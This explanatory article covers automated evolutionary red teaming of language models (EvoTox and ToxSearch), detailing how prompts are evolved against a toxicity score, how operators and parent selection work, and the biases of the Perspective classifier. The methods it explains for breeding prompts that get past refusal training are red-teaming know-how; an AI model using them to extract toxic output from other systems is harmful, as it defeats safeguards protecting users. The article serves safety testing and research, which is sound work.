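# Quality-diversity search for toxic outputs from language models: speciation and the toxicity score

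## Background: models that refuse, and programs that search for prompts

Quality-diversity search for toxic outputs is an automated way of testing language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. A search program writes prompts and sends them to the model being tested, called the target model. A separate program, the toxicity classifier, gives each answer a score between 0 and 1, and the search builds its next prompts from those whose answers scored highest. The method is called "quality-diversity" because the search also keeps several different kinds of prompt instead of only the best one. In this literature, toxicity roughly means text rude or disrespectful enough to make people leave a conversation.

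The method combines safety testing of language models with evolutionary computation, a branch of computer science that borrows from natural selection. Onkar Shelar and Travis Desell of the Rochester Institute of Technology work on this combination. *ToxSearch* (Shelar and Desell, 2025) described a search that evolves prompts using a toxicity score. *Incremental Speciation in Evolutionary Red Teaming of Large Language Models* (Shelar and Desell, 2026) compared ways of sorting these prompts into species while the search runs.

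### How a model answers, and why the answer varies

A language model is a neural network, made of layers of simple calculating units joined by connections of adjustable strength. Training on very large amounts of text sets these strengths, which are called weights. Given a prompt, the model writes its answer one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, and each new token depends on the prompt and everything the model has written so far.

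At each step the network assigns a number $z_i$ to every token in its vocabulary, and a formula turns these numbers into probabilities:

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

The program then draws one token at random according to the probabilities. $T$ is the sampling temperature. Suppose the vocabulary held only three tokens, with the numbers 2, 1 and 0. At a temperature of 1, their probabilities are about 67, 24 and 9 percent; at 0.7, they are about 77, 18 and 4 percent. Lowering the temperature makes the most probable token even more likely, and at 0 the program always picks it. One unusual draw near the start changes the context for every later token, so two runs on the same prompt can produce quite different outputs, sometimes an answer in one and a refusal in the other.

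In *The Instability of Safety*, Larsen (2025) measured how often a model's response to the same harmful request changes between runs. He sent 876 harmful requests to four open models, each at four temperatures with five random seeds (the starting values for the random draws), and had another language model label every reply as a refusal, a partial answer or full compliance. Depending on the model, the label changed at least once for 18 to 28 percent of the requests. For Llama 3.1 8B, a Meta model with 8 billion parameters, labels differed across the five seeds for 5.1 percent of requests at temperature 0, 17.2 percent at 0.7 and 23.6 percent at 1.0. Nothing is random at temperature 0, so Larsen attributes the differences there to rounding on graphics processors and noise in the labelling model.

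His study is a single-author preprint, and the instability in Llama 3.1 8B was concentrated in requests for copyrighted material, 89 percent of which were unstable, meaning that fewer than 16 of the 20 replies got the same label. The rate for requests that bear on toxic language may well be lower. The instability still matters here because the target model in *ToxSearch* was a compressed version of this same Llama model, running at temperature 0.7, and Shelar and Desell scored one answer per prompt. A high score in such a search therefore describes a single answer, which may or may not be typical of the model's answers to that prompt.

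### How training produces refusals

Pre-training, the first stage of training, produces a model that continues text, and the training text includes plenty of abuse and prejudice. Developers then adjust the model in post-training. In supervised fine-tuning, they train it on example exchanges that contain the answers they want. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, they derive a reward from people's preferences between answers and train the model to make high-reward answers more likely. Where the examples and rewards favour declining a harmful request, the model learns to respond with a refusal.

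This procedure gives the model a tendency to refuse that depends on how a request is worded. In *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions*, Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues (2025) sent OpenAI's o3 model two requests for the same technical information, one neutral in tone and one that hinted at bad intent. The model answered the first in full and declined the second. They argue that refusal training teaches a model when to refuse but teaches it too little about what makes an output unsafe. For GPT-5 they changed the reward to $r = h \cdot s$, where $h$ scores how helpful the answer is and $s$ how safe it is, both between 0 and 1. A plainly unsafe answer has $s = 0$, so its reward is zero however helpful it is. A partial answer, or a refusal that offers alternatives, can still receive a substantial reward.

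In *Beyond Shallow Alignment*, Nguyen, Dras and Naseem (2026) compared three other training methods on three models, including Llama 3.1 8B. They wanted refusals that do not depend on a few fragile components of the network, do not reduce the model's general ability, and can be corrected with small edits, but no method achieved all three. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), attacks on safeguards have become harder, but users can still sometimes get harmful output by rephrasing a request.

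Shelar and Desell (2026) automatically count an answer as a refusal if it has one to four sentences, ends in a full stop or question mark, and matches one of 78 fixed patterns. This rule misses a five-sentence refusal with helpful suggestions, the sort that OpenAI's newer training encourages.

### Red teaming by hand

Training leaves gaps, so developers look for them by red teaming, which is testing a model by trying to make it produce harmful output. In manual red teaming, people do this by talking to the model.

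Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues (2022), in *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms*, ran a large exercise of this kind at the AI company Anthropic. They gave 324 crowdworkers a short list of example topics and otherwise let them choose what to try. The workers wrote 38,961 attacks, but about 50 people produced about 80 percent of them. Those people averaged about 620 attacks each and the others fewer than 30, so the dataset mostly reflects what a few dozen people thought to try.

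The exercise also gave early evidence that safety training has an effect. Ganguli and colleagues tested models of 2.7, 13 and 52 billion parameters, and those trained on human feedback became harder to red team as they grew. Models without that training showed no such trend. A different design was the hardest to red team at every size. It used a second model to rank sixteen candidate answers and returned only the least harmful, and it tended to stay harmless by being evasive.

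Manual testers cannot cover every topic of interest, and some companies have adopted automated tools to fill the gaps, according to *Organization Matters* (2025), a qualitative study of how organisations run red teaming. An equally common complaint is that automation widens coverage but lacks the contextual judgement to recognise real-world harm, according to *Who Does What in AI Auditing?* (2026), which reviews studies of the practice. In *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (2025), Bullwinkel, Minnich and colleagues also called the human element crucial, based on their experience at Microsoft.

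### One language model testing another

Earlier in 2022, *Red Teaming Language Models with Language Models* (Perez, Huang and colleagues, 2022) automated the writing of test questions. A "red" language model generates a question $x$, and the target model produces a reply $y$. A classifier $r(x, y)$ then estimates whether the reply is harmful, and the questions that drew harmful replies go on a list of failures for people to study.

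The target was a chatbot built on Gopher, DeepMind's 280-billion-parameter model, and the red model was also Gopher. In the simplest version, the researchers gave the red model a one-line instruction to list questions and sampled half a million of them, more than any team of crowdworkers would have written. The classifier labeled 18,444 of the chatbot's replies, or 3.7 percent, as offensive.

To draw offensive replies more often, Perez and colleagues then trained the red model by reinforcement learning, with the classifier's output as the reward and a penalty for straying too far from how it wrote before. With the weakest penalty, more than 40 percent of the questions drew an offensive reply. But 78 percent of those questions contained the same word, because the red model had found one pattern that worked and kept producing it. With a slightly stronger penalty, the questions were about as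 varied and effective as those that paid human testers had written for an earlier dataset.

The percentages reflect the models of the time. The Gopher chatbot was polite because of a hand-written prompt placed before each conversation, whereas current models go through extensive safety training. The design remains more relevant than the percentages, as do the concerns raised about it in the paper. A biased red model will neglect some subjects, and a flawed classifier will flag harmless replies and miss harmful ones.

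Their method needs only black-box access, which means the tester sends prompts and reads answers without seeing inside the model. White-box methods need the model's weights, typically to compute gradients, which show how a small change to the input would shift the output. Black-box testing works on commercial models that return only text, but without gradients, the search has to rely on the scores of prompts it has already tried.

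### Search by variation and selection

An evolutionary algorithm is one way to search for prompts. It keeps a population of candidate solutions and gives each a fitness, the number the search tries to raise. It makes new candidates by mutation (altering one parent) and crossover (combining two), and selection determines which candidates survive or become parents. Each round is called a generation.

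A harmless example is the search for a short sentence that uses as many different letters as possible. Fitness is the number of different letters divided by 26, and the search starts with three sentences.

| Sentence | Origin | Different letters | Fitness |
|---|---|---|---|
| The brown dog sat down. | starting population | 12 | 0.46 |
| A lazy cat sat here. | starting population | 10 | 0.38 |
| She had a red hat. | starting population | 7 | 0.27 |
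| The brown dog jumped down. | mutation of the first | 14 | 0.54 |
| A lazy brown dog sat down. | crossover of the first and second | 13 | 0.50 |

If selection keeps the best three of the five, the sentences about the cat and the hat are removed. In the next generation, a crossover of the two new sentences can give "A lazy brown dog jumped down", which has 16 different letters and a fitness of 0.62. The algorithm finds such sentences by trying changes and keeping the ones that score well, without any information about which words are rich in rare letters.

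A search for toxic answers replaces the letter count with the toxicity classifier's score for the target model's answer. This score is the prompt's fitness, although the classifier scores only the answer. Random word swaps would mostly produce gibberish, so a second language model, the prompt generator, rewrites and combines the prompts. Corbo, Bancale and colleagues (2025), in *How Toxic Can You Get?*, built a search of this kind with a population of one prompt, which competes in every generation with several rewordings of itself.

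The letter game raises the two questions that matter most for these searches. One is what the search actually maximises. The alphabet typed as one word would score a perfect 1 in the game without being a sentence, because the fitness function counts letters, not meaning. A toxicity score is also a stand-in, and a search will favour whatever scores highly.

A search that doesn't deliberately keep several kinds of prompt can quickly narrow to one. After one generation, all three surviving sentences contain "brown dog". The hat sentence is gone, though it might have led to something better after a few more changes. Shelar and Desell saw the same problem with real prompts. Early versions of *ToxSearch*, which held the population at a fixed size, quickly settled on a single topic and failed to find toxic answers.

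### Measuring how alike two prompts are

A program that keeps different kinds of prompts needs a way to measure how much two prompts differ. Counting shared words is inadequate because two prompts with almost no words in common can ask for the same thing, and adding "not" can reverse a request without changing any other word.

The usual tool is an embedding, a list of numbers that represents a text. A neural network trained for the purpose produces the list, in such a way that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. Each list works like the coordinates of an arrow, and the standard comparison, cosine similarity, measures how nearly two arrows point the same way:

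$$\cos(a,b) = \frac{a \cdot b}{\lVert a \rVert \, \lVert b \rVert}$$

The top of the fraction multiplies the two lists entry by entry and adds the products. Dividing by the bottom removes the effect of the arrows' lengths. The result is 1 for arrows pointing in the same direction, 0 for arrows at right angles and −1 for arrows pointing in opposite directions.

In a made-up example where each embedding has just two numbers, "The cat is asleep" is (0.8, 0.6), "A kitten is napping" is (0.6, 0.8) and "Interest rates rose" is (0.6, −0.8). All three arrows have length 1, so the bottom of the fraction is 1. The two cat sentences have a similarity of 0.8 × 0.6 + 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.96, although they share only the word "is". The first cat sentence and the one about interest rates have a similarity of 0.8 × 0.6 − 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.

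For their species, Shelar and Desell use embeddings of 384 numbers from a small public model called MiniLM, and they turn similarity into a distance between 0 and 1:

$$d = \frac{1 - \cos(a,b)}{2}$$

The cat sentences are then 0.02 apart, and the first is 0.5 from the sentence about interest rates. The distance depends only on the prompts' text, so two prompts can be far apart and still get nearly the same answer from the target model.

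## How prompts are evolved against a toxicity score

### One parent and five rewordings

The simplest of these searches is EvoTox, the one-prompt method of Corbo and colleagues. It starts with a question from HarmfulQA, a public collection of about 1,900 potentially harmful questions. In each generation, the prompt generator rewords the current question five times, each time aiming for one kind of toxic content (racist, sexist, homophobic, insulting or generally toxic). The target model answers each rewording in a fresh chat, so earlier exchanges can't influence the answer. Perspective, a toxicity classifier from Google, then scores each answer on several attributes, such as insult and threat, and EvoTox uses each answer's highest score as the fitness.

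The best rewording becomes the new parent if it scores at least as high as the current parent. Researchers call this a (1+λ) strategy, because one parent competes with λ offspring. Suppose the parent scores 0.20 and its five rewordings score 0.05, 0.12, 0.18, 0.26 and 0.31. The prompt that scored 0.31 becomes the parent, and the prompt generator rewords it next. If none of the next five scores above 0.28, that prompt stays the parent for another generation. A session lasts ten generations, or 50 tests. In preliminary experiments, the average score had levelled off by then, at about 0.35.

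Corbo and colleagues compared four versions of the search. In the basic version, the prompt generator receives only a few examples of rewording and the question to reword. The "informed" version adds the parent's toxicity score, so that the generator can infer which kinds of change work on this target model. The third version also halves scores around the 0.35 plateau, to push the search beyond it. The fourth adds a history of the last five steps.

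### EvoTox against random questions

The four target models were Mistral 7B, Llama 3 8B, Vicuna 13B and DeepSeek-V3, which has 671 billion parameters. Corbo and colleagues paired each with up to three prompt generators: the target model itself, Vicuna, and a version of Vicuna without safety training. They tested eleven pairings in total and repeated every session 100 times.

The main baseline was random search, which used the same number of tests but drew questions at random from HarmfulQA without rewording them. The other baselines were two fixed sets of harmful requests and two kinds of jailbreak, which are attacks written to get past a model's safeguards.

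The EvoTox paper compares sessions by the highest toxicity score each one found. Its effect size is the probability that a randomly chosen EvoTox session beats a randomly chosen baseline session, counting ties as half. A value of 0.5 means no difference, and the paper treats 0.71 or more as large. EvoTox's effect size was above 0.9 against every baseline in every pairing, and it reached 1.0 against random search, with p-values below 0.0001. The effect size measures how often EvoTox scores higher, not by how much, so a method that always scored 0.36 against a baseline's 0.35 would also get 1.0.

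This is good evidence that the whole procedure finds higher scores than ready-made questions do, but weaker evidence that evolution is the reason. Random search omits both the rewording and the selection by score, and the rewordings aim at toxic content from the first generation. No baseline keeps the same prompt generator while choosing parents without regard to score, so the experiment doesn't show how much of the advantage comes from selection.

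Comparing the four versions doesn't settle this either, since all of them select by score. The three without a history did about equally well on average. The two informed ones among them reached the highest peak in about 90 percent of cases, which would be ten of the eleven pairings, but a peak is one extreme result out of 100 sessions. Adding the history made the search significantly worse in every pairing except DeepSeek-V3 with itself. Corbo and colleagues suspect that the longer input distracts the prompt generator.

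The choice of prompt generator made more difference. Searches that used the Vicuna without safety training to generate prompts reached higher scores than searches in which the target model generated its own, with a medium effect size. Larger prompt generators had no consistent advantage. The score therefore depends on the prompt generator as well as the target model, and two target models can be compared only if the same generator was used for both.

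Among the five kinds of rewording, the racist ones won most often for Llama 3 and Mistral, and the homophobic ones for Vicuna and DeepSeek-V3. Their shares reached about 32 and 30 percent, compared with the 20 percent expected if all five kinds were equally effective. Llama 3 refused more often than any other target model. One jailbreak method drew the fewest refusals, but its answers had much lower toxicity scores than EvoTox's. A low refusal rate is a poor substitute for the toxicity score because a model can comply with a request and still write nothing that a toxicity classifier would flag.

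A group of 81 human assessors rated EvoTox's prompts slightly less fluent than the original questions, at −0.14 on a scale from −1 to 1, and more fluent than the jailbreak prompts. Professional psychologists and psychotherapists judged the answers to evolved prompts far more toxic than the answers to the starting questions. The target model took about ten seconds per answer and the classifier about a tenth of a second. Rewording the prompts added a moderate delay, making each test 22 to 35 percent slower on average than in the baselines.

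### ToxSearch: from seed question to score

A search with one parent can follow only one lineage of prompts at a time. *ToxSearch*, which Shelar and Desell published ten months after EvoTox first appeared, keeps a population of prompts and changes them in twelve ways.

Shelar and Desell merged HarmfulQA with a related dataset, removed duplicates, and randomly drew 100 of the remaining 2,481 questions as the starting population. Every run started with the same 100, so differences between runs come from the search.

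The prompt generator is another compressed copy of the target model, Llama 3.1 8B. It runs at a temperature of 0.9, higher than the target's, to produce more varied rewrites. It also has standing instructions for its task, while the target receives only the prompt. Using the same model in both roles is close to what Corbo and colleagues call self-testing. One drawback is that a prompt generator with safety training will sometimes refuse to write the prompts needed for the search.

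The fitness of a prompt $p$ is

$$\hat{F}(p) = s_{\text{toxicity}}\big(\mathcal{M}(\theta_{rg}(p))\big)$$

In the formula, $\theta_{rg}$ is the target model, which the papers call the response generator, and $\theta_{rg}(p)$ is its response to the prompt $p$. $\mathcal{M}$ is the toxicity classifier, again Perspective, which returns a score for each attribute, and $s_{\text{toxicity}}$ selects the toxicity score. EvoTox takes the maximum over several attributes, so a fitness of 0.4 in one search isn't equivalent to 0.4 in the other.

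The hat on $F$ marks an estimate, because the target model answers each prompt only once and the prompt keeps that answer's score for the rest of the run. Shelar and Desell state that they want to characterise the worst-case risk over the allowed prompts. Sampling one answer per prompt helps the search look for that risk, because it can use its limited queries on new prompts instead of repeats. However, the search will breed from prompts that scored high by chance as readily as from reliably effective ones.

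In their 2026 comparison of speciation methods, Shelar and Desell replaced Perspective with OpenAI's moderation tool. The versions with species also multiply a refusal's score by 0.85.

### Which prompts stay in the population

After each generation, *ToxSearch* adds the new prompts to the old ones and sorts them all into three groups. The boundaries depend on $S_{\max}$, the highest score found so far:

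$$\tau_e = \left(1 - \frac{\alpha}{100}\right) S_{\max}, \qquad \tau_r = \frac{\beta}{100}\, S_{\max}$$

A prompt that scores at least $\tau_e$ is an elite. One that scores $\tau_r$ or less is removed from the population, and the rest are non-elites. Shelar and Desell set $\alpha$ to 30 and $\beta$ to 3. If the best score is 0.60, the elite threshold is 0.70 × 0.60 = 0.42. The removal threshold is 0.03 × 0.60 = 0.018, so only prompts whose answers score close to zero are removed.

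Both thresholds move with the best score. If a new prompt reaches 0.80, the elite threshold rises to 0.56, and a prompt with 0.50 that had been an elite becomes a non-elite. A lucky draw therefore does more harm. If the 0.60 was a fluke and the next-best score is 0.50, the threshold would be 0.35 without it, so one unusual answer has removed elite status from every prompt scoring between 0.35 and 0.42.

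Neither the population size nor the number of elites is fixed, because the early versions settled on one topic. If the number of elites were fixed, near-copies of the best prompt could take every place. Instead, any prompt that scores within 30 percent of the best is an elite, so a prompt on another topic that meets this threshold keeps its place however many near-copies there are. The rule doesn't limit the number of copies, though. If 40 of 50 elites concern one topic, a random draw from the elites will still land on that topic four times out of five.

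The ten runs produced 437 distinct elite prompts, with scores from 0.279 to 0.603. Under the ratio rule, a prompt with a score of 0.279 can be an elite only while the best score is below 0.40, so some of these elites must come from runs, or early stages of runs, that had found only low-scoring prompts. Elite status is relative to one run at one moment, so it is a poor guide to how toxic the answer was.

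The description of *ToxSearch* is inconsistent on two points. First, its pseudocode makes the top 30 percent of prompts by rank elites and removes the bottom 3 percent, so a population of 100 would always have 30 elites. Its text and formulas instead use ratios to the best score, which could give two elites or eighty. The ratio reading is probably right, because *Diversifying Toxicity Search in Large Language Models Through Speciation* (Shelar, 2026), which uses *ToxSearch* as a baseline, also describes both percentages as relative to the current maximum. The second inconsistency is harder to resolve. According to the text, the runs removed non-elites because so many low-scoring variants diluted the search, but all three ways of choosing parents require non-elites.

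### How the search chooses parents

*ToxSearch* picks two or three parents in each generation, and the mix depends on how the search has been going. It fits a straight line to the average fitness of each of the last five generations, and the slope shows whether the average is rising or falling.

| Mode | When it applies | Parents |
|---|---|---|
| Exploit | The average falls by more than 0.001 per generation | Two elites and one non-elite |
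| Explore | The best score hasn't changed over the window, and the average isn't falling that fast | One elite and two non-elites |
| Default | Neither condition holds | One elite and one non-elite |

If the five averages are 0.100, 0.099, 0.097, 0.096 and 0.094, the slope is −0.0015, and the search switches to Exploit, drawing more heavily on prompts that have already worked. If the average is steady but the best score has stalled, the search switches to Explore and uses more of the weaker prompts, because the next improvement may come from elsewhere. If the average is falling and the best score has also stalled, Exploit takes priority.

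The average includes prompts about to be removed. Shelar and Desell wanted it to reflect everything the search had tried, and leaving out the failures would inflate it. Their experiments did not compare this three-mode scheme with choosing parents at random, so it is unknown whether switching modes helps.

The prompt generator then applies all 12 operators, which make new prompts from old ones. Ten are mutations, applied to each parent, and two are crossovers, applied to each pair of parents. If each application of an operator yields one prompt, two parents give 22 new prompts and three parents give 36. A run lasts 50 generations.

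### Which kinds of change produced elites

The operators fall into three classes. Those in the first make small changes to a question's words or spelling. Those in the second rewrite the whole question, and one of them is adapted from EvoTox's informed version. The third class, recombination, consists of the two crossovers.

Shelar and Desell ran *ToxSearch* ten times and recorded the outcome of each operator's attempts. The elite-hit rate is the percentage of attempts that immediately entered the population as elites. The invalid rate is the percentage in which the prompt generator refused, failed to write a question or otherwise ignored its instructions. A second elite-hit rate excludes invalid attempts and duplicates. The table shows the lowest and highest operator averages in each class.

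| Class | Elite-hit rate (%) | Invalid rate (%) | Elite-hit rate among valid, new prompts (%) | Mean score change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small changes (5 operators) | 3.0 to 6.3 | 4.8 to 53.6 | 5.7 to 8.3 | −0.06 to −0.07 |
| Whole rewrites (5) | 2.5 to 8.3 | 20.1 to 44.0 | 4.1 to 15.0 | −0.06 to −0.18 |
| Recombination (2) | 2.0 to 2.1 | 0 to 55.7 | 4.6 to 8.7 | −0.06 |

Shelar and Desell conclude that small word changes gave the best results for the budget, but their statistical tests support a narrower claim. The operators differed significantly on every measure in a Kruskal–Wallis test, which checks whether several groups differ at all. Shelar and Desell then compared all 66 pairs of operators and, because so many comparisons will produce some false positives, accepted only p-values below 0.05/66, or 0.000758. By this standard, 34 pairs differed in their invalid rates. Only one pair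 differed in its elite-hit rate, with a p-value of 0.000751, just under the limit.

The operators clearly differ in how many attempts they waste, but the evidence that some are better at finding toxic answers is weak. Most of the waste comes from the prompt generator, as Shelar and Desell acknowledge by treating invalid attempts as a result of its safety training. The ranking could change with a different prompt generator. The operators also ran together, and a prompt made by one could become a parent for another, so the figures don't measure how any of them would do alone.

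The rewrite operator adapted from EvoTox produced the most elites per attempt, with an elite-hit rate of 8.3 percent. Among its valid, new prompts, 15 percent became elites. But 44 percent of its attempts were invalid, and Shelar and Desell recommend using it sparingly. They credit one of the crossovers with the highest elite-hit rate among valid, new prompts, but that operator's rate was 8.7 percent, well below the EvoTox rewrite's 15 percent.

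The non-elite rate, the percentage of attempts that entered the population as non-elites, is harder to interpret. A high rate mostly means that an operator produced usable prompts, while a low one can result from either many elites or many invalid or duplicate prompts. One of the small word changes had the highest rate, 84 percent, because few of its attempts were invalid or duplicated; about 6 percent became elites. One of the crossovers had the lowest, 21 percent. It had no invalid attempts, but its two elite-hit rates imply that about three-quarters of its output consisted of duplicates. So neither a high nor a low rate is reliably better, although an arrow in the published table marks low rates as better and the text describes the small word changes' high rates as a strength.

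The last column of the table gives each operator's mean score change, which is the new prompt's score minus its parent's, or minus the average of the two parents' scores for crossovers. The mean was negative for all twelve operators, at −0.06 to −0.08 for eleven of them and −0.18 for the one adapted from EvoTox. The EvoTox figure looks worse than it is because Shelar and Desell compared that operator's prompts with the highest scorer among the ten best in the population, a much harder standard than an ordinary parent. The differences between operators may not be statistically significant here either, since the reported test statistic of 18.92 would correspond to a p-value of about 0.06 for twelve groups, not the published 0.007.

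A typical change lowered the score, and the search advanced only because it kept the prompts that raised it. For example, a parent with a score of 0.40 might produce five new prompts with scores of 0.20, 0.28, 0.34, 0.42 and 0.46. Their average of 0.34 is below the parent's score, but the next generation can build on the prompt that scored 0.46. With elite-hit rates between 2 and 8 percent, the search needs many attempts for each prompt worth keeping.

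The negative averages don't prove that the operators make prompts worse, because an elite's high score is partly luck. A second answer to the same prompt would probably score lower on average. *ToxSearch* never scores a prompt twice, so its results can't separate any damage done by rewriting from this expected drop.

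## What a toxicity classifier's score means

EvoTox and ToxSearch both take their fitness from Perspective's score, so what they find depends on what that score measures. Jigsaw, a Google subsidiary, launched Perspective in 2017 as a free service to help websites moderate their comment sections. *Bye Bye PERSPECTIVE API* (Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues, 2026) reports that Perspective processed 500 million requests a day at its peak and identifies 61 papers that used it to evaluate language models.

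### How comments became training labels

In Perspective API's *Using Machine Learning to Reduce Toxicity Online*, Jigsaw calls a comment toxic if it is rude, disrespectful or unreasonable and would probably drive someone out of the discussion. This definition concerns the comment's effect on other people in the conversation, not whether it is true, legal or dangerous. Perspective also gives separate scores for severe toxicity, insult, profanity, identity attack, threat and sexually explicit content.

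Jigsaw trained the classifier on millions of comments from sources such as Wikipedia and The New York Times. According to Perspective's developer documentation, which the moderation tool ModsysML reproduces, between three and ten crowdworkers read each comment and marked whether it was toxic. If $k$ of $n$ raters marked it, the comment's label was

$$y = \frac{k}{n}$$

so six raters out of ten gave a label of 0.6. A single label is a rough estimate. If 70 percent of all readers would call a comment toxic, a label from ten raters has a standard error of $\sqrt{0.7 \times 0.3 / 10}$, or about 0.14, and three raters can only produce 0, 0.33, 0.67 or 1.

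Training on millions of labels evens out much of the noise in them, but it doesn't remove real disagreement. In *Designing Toxic Content Classification for a Diversity of Perspectives* (2021), raters disagreed at least somewhat on 85 percent of the comments, and their own experience of harassment affected their judgments. A classifier trained to predict the share of raters who call a text toxic learns the view of an average rater, who may have little in common with the people the text would hurt.

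Hartmann and colleagues point out that the raters' instructions didn't match the public definition of toxicity. Under the definition, a toxic comment is both rude and likely to drive someone away, but under the instructions, either was enough. A rude joke that wouldn't drive anyone away therefore counts as toxic in the training data. Hartmann and colleagues also doubt that toxic comments reliably drive people away, citing an experiment in which people spent less time on social media after researchers removed toxic posts from their feeds.

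The classifier is a neural network that learns to predict the label from the text alone. Lees, Tran and colleagues (2022) designed the model behind Perspective to read raw bytes instead of a fixed vocabulary of words, which helps it handle the variety of languages and spellings online. Conversation AI, the research project that produced Perspective, said its first model scored text by how similar it was to comments that people had called toxic. This explains why harmless text can score high when it shares words with abuse.

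### What a score of 0.7 estimates

Jigsaw presents the score as the probability that a reader would perceive the text as toxic. By this definition, if a text scores 0.7, about seven in ten readers would find it toxic. The score doesn't measure how toxic they would find it. A coarse joke and a veiled death threat should both score 0.7 if seven in ten readers would find each one toxic. A rise from 0.4 to 0.8 means that twice as many readers would find the text toxic, not that the text is twice as bad. The severe toxicity score is also a probability, but for a narrower class of text.

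Hartmann and colleagues dispute even the seven-in-ten reading. According to the technical documentation they cite, Jigsaw normalises the scores on a dataset in which half the texts are toxic. Toxic text is much rarer in most real collections, and the same score then means something else. Suppose that a score $s$ is a correct probability for the balanced dataset, and that the true share of toxic texts is $\pi$. Bayes' rule gives the corrected probability:

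$$P = \frac{\pi s}{\pi s + (1-\pi)(1-s)}$$

If only 5 percent of texts are toxic, a score of 0.7 becomes 0.035 / (0.035 + 0.285), or about 0.11. The formula assumes that toxic and harmless texts look the same in both collections, so 0.11 is an illustration, not an estimate for any particular model.

The correction preserves the order of scores, so it would not affect a search that only ranked prompts. *ToxSearch* uses the ratios between scores, which the correction changes. When the best score is 0.60, a prompt that scores 0.42 just qualifies as an elite, at 70 percent of the best. After the correction for a 5 percent share, the scores become 0.073 and 0.037, so the second prompt falls to 50 percent of the best and loses its elite status. Which prompts *ToxSearch* favors as parents therefore depends partly on a scale that Jigsaw chose for sorting comments.

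### Four answers with misleading scores

If a model politely tells a patient to stop taking a medicine she needs, the answer could kill her, but its toxicity score should be close to zero because few readers would call it rude. Politeness can lower the score even for openly hateful text. In an early test by MIT Technology Review, a call to murder Jews scored 29 percent, and adding "please" and "thank you" reduced it to 7 percent. Jigsaw has since replaced that classifier. A better one would still give the medical answer a low score, because the answer isn't toxic under the definition.

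Conversely, harmless text can get a high toxicity score, such as an answer that swears cheerfully while explaining how to boil an egg. Discourse, which makes forum software, gives a similar example in its guide to Perspective, where a friendly declaration of love contains a swear word. At the default settings, the standard toxicity score would flag this post, but the severe toxicity score would not.

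A refusal can also score high if it repeats an insult from the prompt in order to reject it, because the classifier often fails to detect the purpose of the insulting words. Hartmann and colleagues cite evidence that Perspective labels counterspeech (replies that oppose hateful remarks) as hateful. In a search, such a refusal gives its prompt a high fitness even though the target model did what its developers wanted. This may have happened in *ToxSearch*. Shelar and Desell checked the target model's answers to their 437 elite prompts and classed 25 as refusals. They don't make clear whether the answers they checked were the ones that had received the elite scores or new answers to the same prompts. The refusal penalty they added later lowers a score of 0.50 only to 0.425.

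The last case is a neutral text that names a minority group. AlgorithmWatch's *Automated moderation tool from Google* reports a test of a harmless comment whose writer mentions being a gay man. Perspective scored it 30 percent in English, 71 percent in German and 5 percent in French. In the test by MIT Technology Review, the statement that Jews are human scored 72 percent, far above the call to murder them.

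### Bias from identity terms, dialect and language

*Pinpointing the Bias*, a Google lesson for developers, explains the identity-term problem. Jigsaw had audited the raters' labels for accuracy, and the classifier did well on its test data. A second audit found that most of the training comments that named a race, religion or gender were toxic. The classifier had learned to treat the name itself as a sign of toxicity. This can happen even when every label is correct, because people who write abuse often name the group they are abusing.

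Jigsaw published this failure and ran a public competition to reduce it. *Model Cards for Model Reporting* (2018) proposed that developers report a model's performance separately for different groups of people, and used Jigsaw's toxicity classifier as one of its two examples. The bias remained, and Perspective's documentation lists it as a limitation.

According to Hartmann and colleagues, Perspective also disproportionately flags African-American English and slurs that a group has reclaimed, while it misses much of the hatred directed at marginalised groups. VentureBeat's *Jigsaw's AI-powered toxic language detector is now processing 500 million requests daily* describes Allen Institute research showing that markers of the dialect correlate with toxic labels in hate-speech training data. Jigsaw didn't document who its raters were, so outsiders can measure the disparity but can't tell whether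 it comes from the raters, their instructions or the choice of comments.

Scores also differ between languages and between wordings. *Toxic Bias* (2023) found that Perspective wrongly scores German text as more toxic. It also cites work in which reordering a sentence's words changed its score but not its meaning. Hartmann and colleagues mention an abusive Hindi word that scored 0.10, while the same insult in English scored 0.97.

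These biases complicate the EvoTox result that racist and homophobic rewordings won most often. Answers to such prompts are likely to mention ethnic groups or gay people, and those mentions alone can raise the score. Some of the advantage may therefore come from the classifier's bias rather than from more toxic answers. Corbo and colleagues could have tested this by scoring respectful answers on the same subjects.

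### From comments to model output

Jigsaw built Perspective to assist human moderators and advised against fully automated moderation. Researchers adopted it for language models largely because human evaluation is slow and requires paying people to read large amounts of abuse. The Montreal AI Ethics Institute names the risk to these people's mental health as one reason automatic scoring became standard.

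Length is one difference between a chatbot's answer and a typical comment that matters for the score. Hartmann and colleagues cite a finding that Perspective scored only the first 501 characters of a text, roughly 80 words of English, and that the published documentation omitted this limit. The documentation describes a summary score for the entire comment. Shelar and Desell set a maximum context of 2,048 tokens, which leaves room for answers of more than a thousand words. If the limit applied to their runs, the fitness of a long answer depended only on its opening, and an answer that began with a polite disclaimer and became abusive only after that point would have scored low.

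Whether an answer is toxic also depends on the question. "Yes, all of them" is harmless in reply to a question about which windows to close, but vicious in reply to one about which refugees to deport. Perspective receives only the answer, so it gives the same score in both cases. The classifier that Perez and colleagues used in 2022 took the question as input too. However, Jigsaw's *Research* summarises a study in which seeing the previous comment changed a significant share of human judgments but didn't improve the classifiers.

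Perspective has done poorly at detecting incivility in other kinds of text. A study summarised in the AI Incident Database compared its scores with human ratings of incivility in the news. The study concluded that Perspective wasn't appropriate for the purpose, partly because news sources can be uncivil through sarcasm. Hartmann and colleagues report that, on tweets by members of the US Congress, Perspective's F1 score against human judgments of incivility was 0.33 even at the best possible cut-off. F1 combines the share of flagged texts that are uncivil with the share of uncivil texts that the classifier flags, and a perfect classifier gets 1.

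Among these searches, the EvoTox study has the most relevant check on scores for language models' answers. Psychologists and psychotherapists agreed that its evolved prompts drew more toxic answers. Their judgment doesn't show that an answer scored 0.6 is worse than one scored 0.5, or that either score means the same for a chatbot's answer as for a comment.

Perspective may also have shaped some of the models it later scored. Hartmann and colleagues found that Google and DeepMind had used it to remove toxic text before training their models. Training data filtered this way contains less of the toxic text that Perspective detects but just as much of what it misses. Low scores for a model trained on this data could reflect the filtering.

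### Where the elite prompts fall on the scale

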